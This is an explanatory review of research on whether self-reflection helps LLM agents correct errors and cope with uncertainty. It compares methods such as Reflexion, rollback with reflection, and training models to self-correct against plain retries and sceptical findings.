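# Does self-reflection make AI agents better at correcting errors and handling uncertainty?

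## What reflection is and what it is compared with

In AI research, self-reflection is a separate step in which an AI agent examines its own output or actions in writing and uses that text in what it does next. An agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching a shop or running a program, instead of answering a single question. The idea of self-reflection borrows from human learning. *SAMULE* (Ge, Romeo and colleagues, 2025) supports its reflection method by citing studies in which learners who explained worked examples to themselves did better than those who did not. Researchers disagree about whether agents benefit in a similar way. They disagree partly about the evidence, but a good part of the disagreement arises because "self-reflection" covers several procedures, which different experiments combine in different ways and compare with different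 alternatives.

### Agents, steps and trials

A language model takes a prompt, returns a continuation, and keeps nothing from one call to the next. To work as an agent, it needs a second component, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness is an ordinary program that writes the prompts, passes the model's chosen actions to outside tools, puts the results into the next prompt and calls the model again. Unless someone retrains the model, a lesson from a mistake can therefore carry over only as text that the harness puts into a later prompt.

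In an invented example, a shopper asks an agent for brown waterproof walking boots in size 42 for under €90. The model reads the request and the shop's front page, writes a line or two of reasoning and issues a search. The shop returns a page of results, which is the agent's next observation. The model reasons about it, opens a product, and continues in this way until it buys something. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of recorded agent failures, uses "step" for one action and the observation it returns. A trial is one complete attempt at a task, from the starting state to success, failure or a step limit. Trials in *BenchTrace* average 6 steps for web shopping and 107 for a grid-navigation game. In the *VRL-Bench* experiments (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), every new trial starts from the beginning. The agent has no rollback, meaning it cannot restore an earlier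 state to undo a single action.

An agent reasons at every step, whether or not it reflects. Reflection is a separate step in which the agent examines its own work, though the boundary between reasoning and reflection can blur. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by trial and error to reason, came to re-evaluate its first approach in the middle of an answer without an outside loop prompting it. The non-reflective baseline is the same agent with the same model, tools and task but no reflection step, though it may still reconsider its work as it goes along.

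### Three places for reflection

An agent can reflect before it commits itself, while a trial is under way, or after a trial has failed.

Just before the purchase, the harness could ask the model whether the basket matches the request. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes two well-known methods of this type. Self-Refine has the model draft, criticise and revise in a loop, while CRITIC accepts a revision only after checking it with a tool, such as a code interpreter or a search engine. The tool matters because purely internal criticism happens "in imagination, not reality", as *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) puts it. An action that looks excellent can run into a physical obstacle the model had not foreseen.

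Once a trial is under way, the agent can compare real outcomes with what it expected. *K^2-Agent* (2026), a system for operating mobile devices, makes that comparison after every action. The agent in *SAMULE* predicts the user's reply and reflects only if the actual reply differs from the prediction. Ge and colleagues designed this for conversations, where the agent may not get a second trial in which to apply a lesson. Immediate outcomes can mislead, though. For example, a search for waterproof boots that returns forty pairs looks like progress even if none of them is waterproof. The robot-planning method in *Learning from Trials and Errors* therefore also rescores earlier actions later, with hindsight.

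After a failed trial, an agent can write a lesson for the next one, as in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). For example, under the prompts printed in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), an agent that has just failed to get through a maze writes at most five sentences describing the strategy it followed, the specific reason that strategy failed, with coordinates, and one concrete alternative. The next attempt starts without the transcript of the failed one, so the agent loses anything those sentences leave out. The lesson also comes too late to help the trial that produced it, whereas a check before an action, such as a purchase, might prevent the error.

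### What the step contains

Adding reflection after a failed trial usually adds four things at once: a judge of whether the trial succeeded, an extra model call that uses more computation, a written diagnosis produced by that call, and a memory that carries the diagnosis forward. Shinn and colleagues treat the judge, the writer and the memory as separate components, which need not be used together. The judge can be crude. In one household task, it was a rule that triggered reflection after more than thirty actions, or after the same action had repeatedly drawn the same response. A harness could also tell the agent only that it had failed, or give it the raw transcript without a diagnosis.

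Bai and colleagues separated writing a lesson from using it. In some of their runs, the model still wrote reflections after each failure, but the harness withheld them from the next trial with a fixed probability. Without a separation like this, when an agent with all four parts improves, any one of them may be the cause. The judgement alone could help a good deal, since the agent uses it to decide when to try again and when to stop.

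### Where the feedback comes from

How well a model can diagnose its errors depends on the information it has. Without feedback, it has only the task and its own answer, and reflection amounts to intrinsic self-correction. Van Duijn and colleagues ask why a model capable of the better answer would not have given it in the first place. One possible reply is that checking an answer is easier than producing it, which may well be true of some tasks and false of others.

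External feedback comes from outside the model. In the boots example, it could be an error message at the checkout or a note from the shopper that the wrong pair has arrived. *Analysis of Architecture Options for Foundation-Model-Based Agents* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists other models, human users and the environment in which the agent acts among the possible sources.

An oracle signal is feedback based on the correct answer. An agent in real use would not have this feedback, but in the question-answering experiments of Shinn and colleagues, the agent learned after each trial whether its answer matched the answer key. This is valuable because it exposes wrong answers and also keeps the agent from needlessly revising right ones.

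### Noticing an error and repairing it

A model can recognize that a trial failed without knowing why. Huang and colleagues tested two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, on 1,821 annotated trials from six tasks. They asked three questions: whether the agent's performance left room for improvement, at which steps the failure occurred, and what exactly the failure was. The models got the first question wrong on only about 6% of trials, but fewer than 30% of trials passed all three questions in sequence. More trials were ruled out by a wrong diagnosis than for any other reason.

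The 6% probably makes the models look better than they are. The trials were chosen because they contained failures, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored very well. In a group travel-planning task, where the mistakes were subtler, accuracy on the first question dropped to 60% for Qwen3-32B and 66% for GPT-4.1.

The same experiment tested whether a correct diagnosis goes with better behaviour. After seeing an earlier failure, an agent resumed the same trial or a different one just before the point where the same kind of mistake could occur. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided the repeat in 48.5% of cases where the model had answered all three questions correctly, and in 37.3% of the others. Agents avoided the repeat less often when the model had noticed the failure and located it correctly, whether or not its diagnosis was correct, than in the remaining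 cases (34.6% against 39.6%). These are associations, and mistakes that are easy to explain may also be easy to avoid. But they fit Huang and colleagues' explanation that pointing to the right step while naming the wrong cause can mislead the agent.

An error counts as repaired only if the wrong result becomes right after reflection, not if the agent merely notices it. Reflection can also cause damage, which means turning a right result into a wrong one. For example, an agent with the right boots in its basket might reflect and swap them for the wrong ones.

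### What counts as uncertainty

Proponents often credit reflection with more than the correction of mistakes; it is also supposed to make agents robust to uncertainty. Robustness has a fairly clear meaning, namely performance that declines gently when conditions depart from normal. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn this into a ratio. If Acc₀ is the share of tasks that an agent completes under normal conditions, and Acc₁ the share it completes when its tools malfunction, then its robustness to faults is

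R = min(Acc₁ / Acc₀, 1).

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75 for robustness. An agent that completes 20% of its tasks in both conditions scores a perfect 1, so an agent can be robust in this sense and still fail most of its tasks. The same ratio measures robustness to reworded instructions and to changes in the format of the environment. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish robustness from consistency, which is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and from predictability, which is whether its stated confidence tracks its success.

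"Uncertainty" is the less precise term. It can come from the instructions, as when the shopper hasn't said whether the boots should be a men's or a women's fit. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that acting on a guess can lead to irreversible mistakes. It may be better to abstain, which includes asking the shopper before doing anything. Uncertainty can also come from the observations, as when a product's title reads "waterproof" and its description "water-resistant". According to *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026), such noise can trigger unnecessary reflection because the system struggles to distinguish a meaningful signal from an artefact of bad data.

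Tools are another source of uncertainty. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) exposes agents to timeouts, rate limits, truncated replies and stale data. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) also tampers with tool responses, across 557 software environments, to produce training examples from which a model can learn to reflect and recover. Conditions may also be unfamiliar. For example, an online shop may have rearranged its pages or may sell goods unlike anything in the model's training data.

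Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that much of this uncertainty lies outside the model, and that no amount of introspection on the model can estimate that part. If the stock page is out of date, an agent won't find out by rereading its own reasoning, but it might by reloading the page. Reflection can help with external problems only if it leads the agent to look again, ask someone, or hold off.

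### One task, with the lesson and without it

Suppose that in its first trial the agent searches for waterproof walking boots, opens the first result, selects brown and size 42, sees a price of €85 and buys. The shopper rejects the order without saying why, and the agent starts again from the front page. Without reflection, the second trial is a plain retry, which carries over no text from the first. Reflection gives the agent a lesson from the first trial in addition to the request.

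In one version of the story, the boots are described as "water-resistant". The model reviews the trial and writes that the colour, size and price were correct but the boots were not waterproof, and that the agent should read the description before buying. On the next trial, the agent opens the same boots, reads the description, goes back to the results and buys the second pair on the list, which is the right one. Without the lesson, it may well pick the first result again for the same reasons.

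In another version, the boots are waterproof, but €85 is the price of the smaller sizes and size 42 costs €95. The higher price appeared only in the order summary, and the model overlooks it. It writes instead that the colour selection must have failed to register, and that the agent should select brown again and confirm it. The agent returns to the same boots, confirms the colour and fails again. In a plain retry, the agent isn't given this mistaken explanation. Because a model's choices vary somewhat from run to run, this time the agent happens to search for "hiking boots", opens a different pair at €79 and succeeds.

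The two lessons are equally fluent and specific, and a reader can't tell from the wording which one is bad. Bai and colleagues write that a failed attempt "does not determine a unique repair", and they recorded both patterns in WebShop, a simulated online store. In two runs that began with the same failed trial, the agent with a stored reflection was still failing at its sixth trial, while the agent that simply retried explored a different product and succeeded at its second. In another case, an agent failed at a task to buy foundation make-up, but the record showed that it had selected the requested shade correctly. A model that read this record advised keeping the shade and trying a different product, and the next trial succeeded.

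Cases like these show what can happen, but not how much reflection helps, because an agent that succeeds after writing a lesson might have succeeded anyway. Measuring the effect requires running the same agent many times on the same tasks, with and without the reflection step. It also requires deciding what the agent without reflection does after its first failure, since it could either give up or simply retry. A reflective agent could easily beat one that gives up but do no better than one that retries. To isolate the causal effect of reflection, only the reflection step should differ between the two versions.

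## The case that reflection lets agents learn from mistakes

A failed trial produces useful information. If an agent fails to buy the right boots, its transcript still contains what the search returned, which sizes the shop had and where the price changed. A plain retry discards all of this. The harness could paste the whole transcript into the next prompt, but transcripts are long and mostly irrelevant to the failure. A short diagnosis should keep the useful part, and the next trial can use it without any retraining.

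Proponents often compare reflection with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score is often a single verdict of success or failure at the end. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) points out that such a verdict does not identify which assumption was mistaken or which decision mattered. If every attempt in a batch fails, all the scores are the same and training has no better attempt to favor, even if anyone reading the transcripts could see the problem. A written diagnosis such as "read the description before buying" carries more information than the verdict. The diagnosis may be wrong, but the argument requires only that agents do better on average with such diagnoses than they would by starting afresh.

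### How Reflexion turns a failure into a lesson

Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the classic implementation of this idea. It starts with an actor, the model that attempts the task, and adds an evaluator that judges the attempt, a reflection writer and a memory.

The actor attempts the task and the evaluator scores the trial. If the trial fails, the writer receives the transcript, the score and any earlier lessons, and produces a new lesson in the first person. The harness adds the lesson to the memory, resets the environment and starts the next trial with the memory in the prompt. The memory usually holds one to three lessons, so the oldest ones drop out. The loop stops once the evaluator accepts a trial or the agent reaches a limit, which in the question-answering experiments was three consecutive failures on the same question. Shinn and colleagues call the lesson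 a "semantic" gradient signal. It gives the agent a direction for changing its behaviour, much as a gradient in ordinary training gives the direction for adjusting a model's weights.

One of their transcripts shows how a lesson can help. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, picked up the mug, then went to desk 2 and tried twice to use a lamp that wasn't there. Afterward it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. It succeeded on the second trial in three actions, although it again took the mug first, contrary to its own advice. The first trial had failed because the agent was at the wrong desk, not because it took the mug first. The useful part of the lesson was probably the lamp's location, and the mistaken diagnosis did no harm.

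### What Reflexion gained in 2023

That transcript comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where Shinn and colleagues ran a GPT-3 agent on 134 tasks. The simulation signals only that a task is complete, so a crude rule ended any trial in which the agent took more than 30 actions or repeated the same action and got the same response for more than three cycles. The reflective agent then wrote a lesson before starting again, while the baseline agent started a new trial in a reset environment without reflecting.

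The baseline was therefore a plain retry, a control that many later studies lack. Its success rate stopped rising between the sixth and seventh trials. The reflective agent kept improving over twelve trials and solved 130 of the 134 tasks, an advantage of 22 percentage points. Both agents had the extra trials and the failure rule, so the gain came from the text that the reflective agent carried forward. It is less clear whether the diagnosis in that text produced the gain. Shinn and colleagues explain that memory helped partly because the agent could search a room thoroughly over several trials, and a bare list of the drawers already searched might have been enough for that.

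Reflexion tested whether a written reflection helps more than seeing the previous attempt, using 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. One version of the agent received its most recent transcript before trying again, and another also received a written reflection. The reflection added 8 points. Plain retries corrected none of the wrong answers. An oracle signal told the agents which answers were wrong, so the absolute scores would not carry over to real use. But the baseline agents also retried the questions they had failed, so the signal alone can't explain why reflection helped and retrying did not.

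In programming, the Reflexion agent wrote up to six tests of its own, ran its code against them and reflected on the failures. GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, rose from 80% to 91%. A smaller experiment on 50 hard Rust problems measured the effects of tests and reflection separately. The plain model solved 60%, and adding tests without reflection left that unchanged. With reflection but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not tell when its code was already correct and kept making harmful edits. With both, it solved 68%, a gain of only four problems over the plain model. On MBPP, another Python set, Reflexion did slightly worse than the plain model (77% against 80%). Programs that passed the agent's own tests were still wrong about 16% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

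Two other results from 2023 limit the claim. Shinn and colleagues stopped testing on WebShop after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improvement and wrote unhelpful reflections. A much weaker model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues concluded that useful self-correction emerges in stronger models, and they expected the method to improve as models did. Later results are mixed. In 2026 experiments by Bai and colleagues, Reflexion beat plain retries in four of six settings.

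### Retrying only the wrong answers

A lesson can contain anything from a few keywords to a full worked solution, and some kinds may help more than others. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested eight kinds with nine models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in fields such as law, medicine and mathematics. Each model first answered every question. For each wrong answer, the model received the question, its own reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation of its error, a list of error keywords, a new solution, step-by-step instructions and general advice. A program blanked out the correct answer's letter and wording in these texts, and the model tried the question again with one or more of them in its prompt. In the retry condition, the prompt included only a notice that the earlier answer had been wrong.

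Every kind of reflection improved every model's score. But the procedure guarantees that no score can fall. Only wrong answers got a second attempt, so reflection could repair answers and never damage them. If R₀ is the number of questions a model answered correctly at first and R₁ the number it repaired, its final accuracy is

(R₀ + R₁) / 1000,

which cannot be lower than R₀ / 1000. The answer key, acting as an oracle signal, has already decided which answers to reopen.

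Agents in the retry condition received the same help, so their results show roughly how much the selection and a second attempt contribute by themselves. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the nine models.

| Model | First answer | Retry only | Advice | Explanation | Solution | All kinds combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.6 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 87.6 | 92.5 | 93.2 |
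| Claude 3 Opus | 79.2 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 90.8 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.1 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 81.2 | 81.8 | 81.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.6 | 48.1 | 59.1 | 65.5 | 60.0 | 67.2 |

Across all nine models, retrying alone added between 4.1 and 10.7 points. GPT-4 corrected only 41 of its 214 wrong answers on the retry, or 19%. If each question had four options, like the printed sample, blind guessing would have corrected 25%.

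Written reflections added much more for most models, but the largest gains came from the texts most likely to leak the answer. A model given the answer C can write a solution that leads to C without naming it. Renze and Guven acknowledge that the explanations, instructions and solutions leaked information indirectly. General advice probably leaks less, and for GPT-4 it added only 1.3 points more than a retry. Llama 2 70B gained 11 points more from advice than from a retry, which is harder to dismiss. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, all the reflections together added 0.2 points. The experiment shows that models can use good hints, but it is much weaker evidence that they can write good hints without seeing the answer.

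Later comparisons have not always tested whether retrying without reflection works as well. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) compared five rounds of Reflexion with a single attempt. GPT-4o's success rate in WebShop rose from 82% to 98%, in contrast to the flat result of 2023, but five attempts without reflection might also have raised it. Models trained to reason at length levelled off within one or two rounds, while the others often needed four or five. Perhaps the reasoning models were already doing some of the reflection during their first attempt.

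*DecompGym* (2026) compares retrying with reflection to making a fresh attempt, and provides some of the best recent evidence for reflection. Its agents design algorithms that break a large optimization problem into smaller parts. Both versions of the agent continued from the same failed first attempts in 119 cases. One retry with reflection solved 94 of them, while one fresh attempt solved 67. Within three total attempts, the reflective agents solved 963 of 972 cases. The agents without reflection needed ten attempts to reach that level.

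The reflective agents also received the previous program and the judge's reasons for rejecting it, and the experiment does not separate the effects of this information from those of the advice. The judge's reasons probably mattered a lot. It rejected 64 of the fresh attempts, 63 of them because they claimed without proof to have found the best possible solution. An agent that has read this objection can easily avoid the same mistake, but one given only the original task has no way of knowing about it. The reflective agents did learn from mistakes, but an outside judge identified those mistakes for them. The benefit also depended on the model. With three attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 78 of 81 problems with reflection and 61 without. GPT-6 Luna, whose failures were mostly due to solutions that weren't good enough, solved 75 with reflection and 76 without.

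### Reviewing a trial while it is under way

An agent that reflects only after a trial has failed loses the progress it made before its mistake. Reflecting during the trial can identify a wrong action but does not undo it. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore combine reflection with rollback in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*. Their method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, saves a checkpoint before every action and must determine when to review the trial, where to resume it and what to remember.

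The agent can ask for a review at any time by giving a reason, but it can't order a rollback. A separate reviewer, which is the same language model with a different prompt, decides whether to continue or go back. Reviews also take place on a schedule, in case the agent is stuck and hasn't noticed. After each decision to continue, the reviewer gives an urgency ρ between 0 and 1, and the next scheduled review follows after

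L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

steps. The experiments used a range of 4 to 8 steps, so an urgency of 1 brings the next review after four steps and an urgency of 0 after eight.

If the reviewer decides to go back, the model identifies a stretch of the trial that probably contains the decisive error and chooses the latest checkpoint within it that avoids the problem, to keep as much good work as possible. The memory carries over the goal, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and the reason for the latest failure. It omits the agent's current state because the rollback has made that information false. The prompt also requires the model to state the conditions under which an action failed, because a note saying only that it "does not work" would discourage the agent from trying it anywhere in the next attempt.

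In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put a soap bottle on the toilet. It searched three cabinets, took a spray bottle by mistake and put that on the toilet. After the rollback, the spray bottle was back in its cabinet, but the agent's memory still listed what the three cabinets contained. The agent then went to the countertop, which it had not yet searched, and found the soap bottle there.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with three models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (simulated school science experiments) and GAIA (questions that require web searches and work with files). It had the highest average success rate with each model, beating the best alternative by 3.09, 6.57 and 3.04 points. The 6.57-point margin was with DeepSeek-V3, where the best alternative was an agent with no recovery method. That agent also did better than Reflexion, which was limited to two trials. None of the alternatives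 simply retried the task from the start, so we can't tell from these margins how much reflection adds beyond another attempt.

The ScienceWorld experiments are more informative, because Yu and colleagues ran reflection and rollback separately. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Neither | Reflection only | Rollback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4 | 34.0 | 35.4 | 36.7 |
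| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.9 | 70.5 | 69.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 79.7 |

In the rollback-only version, the reviewer still ran, but the acting agent did not see its notes. Showing the agent those notes added 7.4 points with DeepSeek-V3, 5.5 with Qwen3.8-27B and only about 1.3 with Qwen3-14B. A substantial part of the gain seems to come from the written notes, at least for the two stronger models. The comparison may understate reflection's contribution, since the rollback-only agent still relied on a written review to decide when and how far to go back. However, the full method made about ten extra model calls per task with DeepSeek-V3.

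An agent can also carry a wrong lesson through a rollback. In another ALFWorld task, the agent had to clean a cloth, but it had picked up a hand towel and could hold only one thing. Each time it tried to take the cloth, the simulation returned "Nothing happens." The agent recorded, in several slightly different wordings, that the cloth could not be picked up. The fourth rollback returned it to the start with its hand empty, but it immediately took the towel again and had not completed the task when its 100 steps ran out. The method also requires an environment that can be reset, so it cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

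### Training models to reflect

The methods so far rely on prompts to make a model reflect, and a model may be bad at reflecting. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, asked agents in WebShop to estimate their progress on the task before each action. The success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one case, the agent assumed it had selected a colour that was only available.

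The researchers then gave the models example trials to imitate, with progress estimates that the same model had written after learning how each trial ended. Success rates rose to 59.6% and 47.3%, a little above the original rates. But when random numbers and made-up reasons replaced the estimates, the models still reached 57.8% and 45.3%. The content of the reflections therefore added only about 2 points for each model, and the rest of GPT-5.1's gain came from seeing example trials at all.

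If hindsight improves reflection, training might build that benefit into the model. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, the best-known early attempt, which trained a model to improve its own answers without external feedback. On a set of mathematics problems, the trained model's second answers were 4.4 points more accurate than its first. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training, and the share of right answers it made wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. Much of what the model learned was to leave correct answers alone. The 4.4-point gain doesn't include the improvement that training brought to the first answers, but it is small and concerns single answers rather than trials with many steps.

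Newer methods use reflection to produce training material. In *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model makes four attempts at a task, diagnoses each one and identifies the turn where it went wrong. It then restarts from that turn with its own advice in the prompt. The method deletes this advice before training the model on the improved attempts, so the model has to learn to act well without it. *Agent-Reflex* also removes the hints that helped produce its examples, and keeps only the examples that pass an automatic check. An agent trained this way may perform better without writing any reflection during use, because it has already learned from attempts that reflection helped correct.

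Shi and colleagues compared eight attempts per task under ordinary reinforcement learning with four attempts plus four retries under their method, which also required extra model calls for the diagnoses. With a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average score on ALFWorld rose from 0.720 under a standard training method to 0.928 under theirs. Most of this gain did not depend on reflection, since the score was still 0.894 without the reflect-and-retry step. Removing a different feature, which gives extra weight to successful attempts, lowered the score more, to 0.881. Reflection mattered more on a set of school mathematics problems, where removing it eliminated 0.159 of a total gain of 0.247, and in WebShop, where removing it eliminated 0.035 of 0.049. A small part of these losses comes from also losing a feature that limits training to the part of an attempt after the error, because that feature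 needs reflection to locate the error. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports gains of up to 81% in multi-step tasks from a related loop, but that figure combines the effects of reflection and the training that consolidates it.

Ma and colleagues trained an agent using its own hindsight. The agent estimates its progress at each step, then reviews the whole transcript, including the outcome, after the trial and estimates its progress again. Training rewards actions that increased progress according to the later estimates, and rewards estimates made during the trial that agree with the later ones. In WebShop, average success late in training was 5.8 to 11.6 points higher than for models that also estimated their progress but received no reward for doing so.

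Some of this improvement came from a preliminary stage in which the models imitated successful trials that a larger model had annotated. Ma and colleagues also trained versions that had this stage followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. Going by each version's best result, the rewards based on hindsight added 6.6 points for the smallest model and 4.7 for each of the other two. That is most of the improvement for the smallest and largest models, but the preliminary stage contributed more for the middle one, about 7 of its 11.7 points.

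## The case that reflection is mostly another try

Much of the evidence for reflection comes from agents that had help, either from an answer key that picked out the questions to reopen or from a judge that explained what was wrong. Sceptics question how much reflection adds without that help. The model that reviews an answer is the same one that wrote it, with the same training and the same task. Its prompt now also contains its own answer and an instruction to look again. If the model missed the error the first time, the sceptics argue, it has nothing new to help it find the error the second time. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls this problem circularity. Self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and self-criticism cannot supply a fact the model doesn't know.

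On this view, reflection could still raise scores because a model's answers vary from run to run, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. The written diagnosis would contribute nothing. If so, answers written after reflection without outside feedback should be no more accurate, on average, than answers written from scratch, which researchers can test.

### Self-correction in 2023

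*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence for the sceptical position. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and the HotpotQA set that Shinn and colleagues had used. In one version, an oracle signal ended the loop as soon as the answer was right. In the other, called intrinsic self-correction, the model decided whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

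| Model and task | First answer | Two rounds, with oracle | Two rounds, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the oracle and fell without it. As in Renze and Guven's experiment, scores could not have fallen with the oracle. Guessing could also explain some of the gains with the oracle. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that guessed among the options not yet rejected would correct half of its errors within two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reflecting. GPT-4 would have reached 91% by guessing, well above its actual 85.5%.

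GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA probably collapsed largely because the review prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, which implied that there were some. Wrong options in this test often look relevant, so a model prompted to find a problem can easily reject a correct answer. Other wordings did less damage to GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model. When the prompt asked it to verify whether its answer was correct, its accuracy fell by half a percentage point, or one question out of 200, on each of two tasks after two rounds. Llama 2's accuracy fell heavily under every wording. The experiments are therefore good evidence that intrinsic self-correction did not help these models, but weaker evidence that it generally does harm.

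Huang and colleagues also compared debate with majority voting. Three copies of GPT-3.5 answered the GSM8K questions and then debated their answers for two rounds, producing nine responses per question. They scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But the most common of nine independent answers was right 88.2% of the time. With six responses, voting scored 85.3% and debate 83.2%. Debate is not quite self-reflection, because each copy reads answers it didn't write. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) found that no form of self-inspection beat repeated sampling in small models when both used the same amount of compute.

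Some reported gains came from an unclear first prompt. In one task from the original Self-Refine experiments, a model had to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that every concept was required, but during review the model was asked which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, revision raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement into the first prompt, the first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

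### People and models revising the same answers

People often improve their work by looking at it again, but models might fail where people would succeed. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested both with the same two-pass procedure. In the first pass, a person or model answers from the task alone. In the second, they see the task again with an earlier answer, which they can keep or change. That answer may be their own, come from another reviser of the same type, or come from a model if the reviser is a person and from a person if the reviser is a model.

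There were three tasks. The first was to read a film review and estimate the writer's rating from 1 to 10 (908 reviews). The second was to pick which of four explanations led to a given answer, possibly a wrong one, to a mathematics question (709 questions). The third was to answer questions about the order of events in a written account (250 questions). The people were non-expert crowdworkers in India, usually four or five per item, and the models were five well-known systems from 2024 and early 2025.

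Tao and colleagues measured the change between passes as reflection gain. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the scores on the first and second pass, on a scale where higher is better, then

RG = (φ₂ − φ₁) / |φ₁| × 100%.

The table gives reflection gain as a relative change, in percent. When the average person's accuracy on the mathematics task rose 5 points, from 83% to 88%, the reflection gain was 6%. For the film ratings, φ is the negative of the mean squared error, so a positive gain means a smaller error.

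| Reviser | Film ratings | Mathematics explanations | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | +17.8 | +6.0 | +4.7 |
| Mistral Large | −5.1 | −1.0 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −8.4 | +0.6 | −3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −11.5 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o | −14.8 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −29.2 | −1.7 | +2.2 |

People improved on all three tasks. The models did about as well as before on the two tasks with objective answers, and all of them got worse at estimating film ratings.

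Reflection gain compares a model's second answer with its first, so it doesn't measure whether a fresh second answer would have done as well. Tao and colleagues therefore ran each model ten times in two ways, with and without its first answer in the prompt. On the mathematics task, the two versions were statistically indistinguishable for four of the five models, and Claude did about 2 points worse when it saw its earlier answer. All five models rated films significantly worse when they saw their earlier rating. These results are close to what the sceptics predict. The one exception was the event-ordering task, where Claude scored 54.8% with reflection and 53.0% without, a difference unlikely to be chance. Tao and colleagues overlook this result when they write that no model improved significantly, though the gain amounts to only four or five questions out of 250.

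The swaps between people and models help explain the losses. Someone else's answer is a second opinion, so a good reviser should be able to benefit from it. For almost every source, people's revisions did no net harm, even when they revised film ratings from models that had been more accurate than their own first attempts. Models nearly always made other models' film ratings worse. They mostly improved people's ratings, which had started out less accurate than the models' own. Tao and colleagues conclude that a revising model pulls any answer toward the one it would have given itself, which helps if the original was worse and hurts if it was as good or better. On the mathematics task, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, improved answers from most sources.

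On the mathematics task, models clearly had some sense of which answers were doubtful, since they changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. For film ratings the ratio was only about 0.9 to 1.6. Part of the difficulty was finding a better answer. When an oracle told the models which answers were wrong, without revealing the right ones, Mistral and Llama corrected only 17% of them. Guessing among the three remaining options would have corrected 33%. GPT-4o matched that figure, Claude corrected 37% and DeepSeek-R1 41%. The weaker models benefited from the oracle mainly because it stopped them from changing right answers.

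### How far to trust the comparison with people

The second-pass prompt described the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own, and asked the reviser to agree or disagree. This wording may encourage disagreement. For the film ratings, Tao and colleagues tried a neutral prompt that told the model to revise only if it found a specific error. The models then revised far less often. Their performance still fell, but by less, so the original instruction caused part of the damage.

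The human gains also need careful interpretation. When Tao and colleagues measured how far people agreed with each other on the second pass, they pooled revisions of people's own answers with revisions of other people's answers. If the accuracy figures use the same pool, part of the human gain may come from seeing a second opinion. People also began with larger errors on film ratings than any of the models (a mean squared error of 2.43, against 1.59 to 2.01), so they had more room to improve. But the three best annotators, who started at 1.60, improved by about a quarter. When judging the order of events, the average person improved by less than 2 points.

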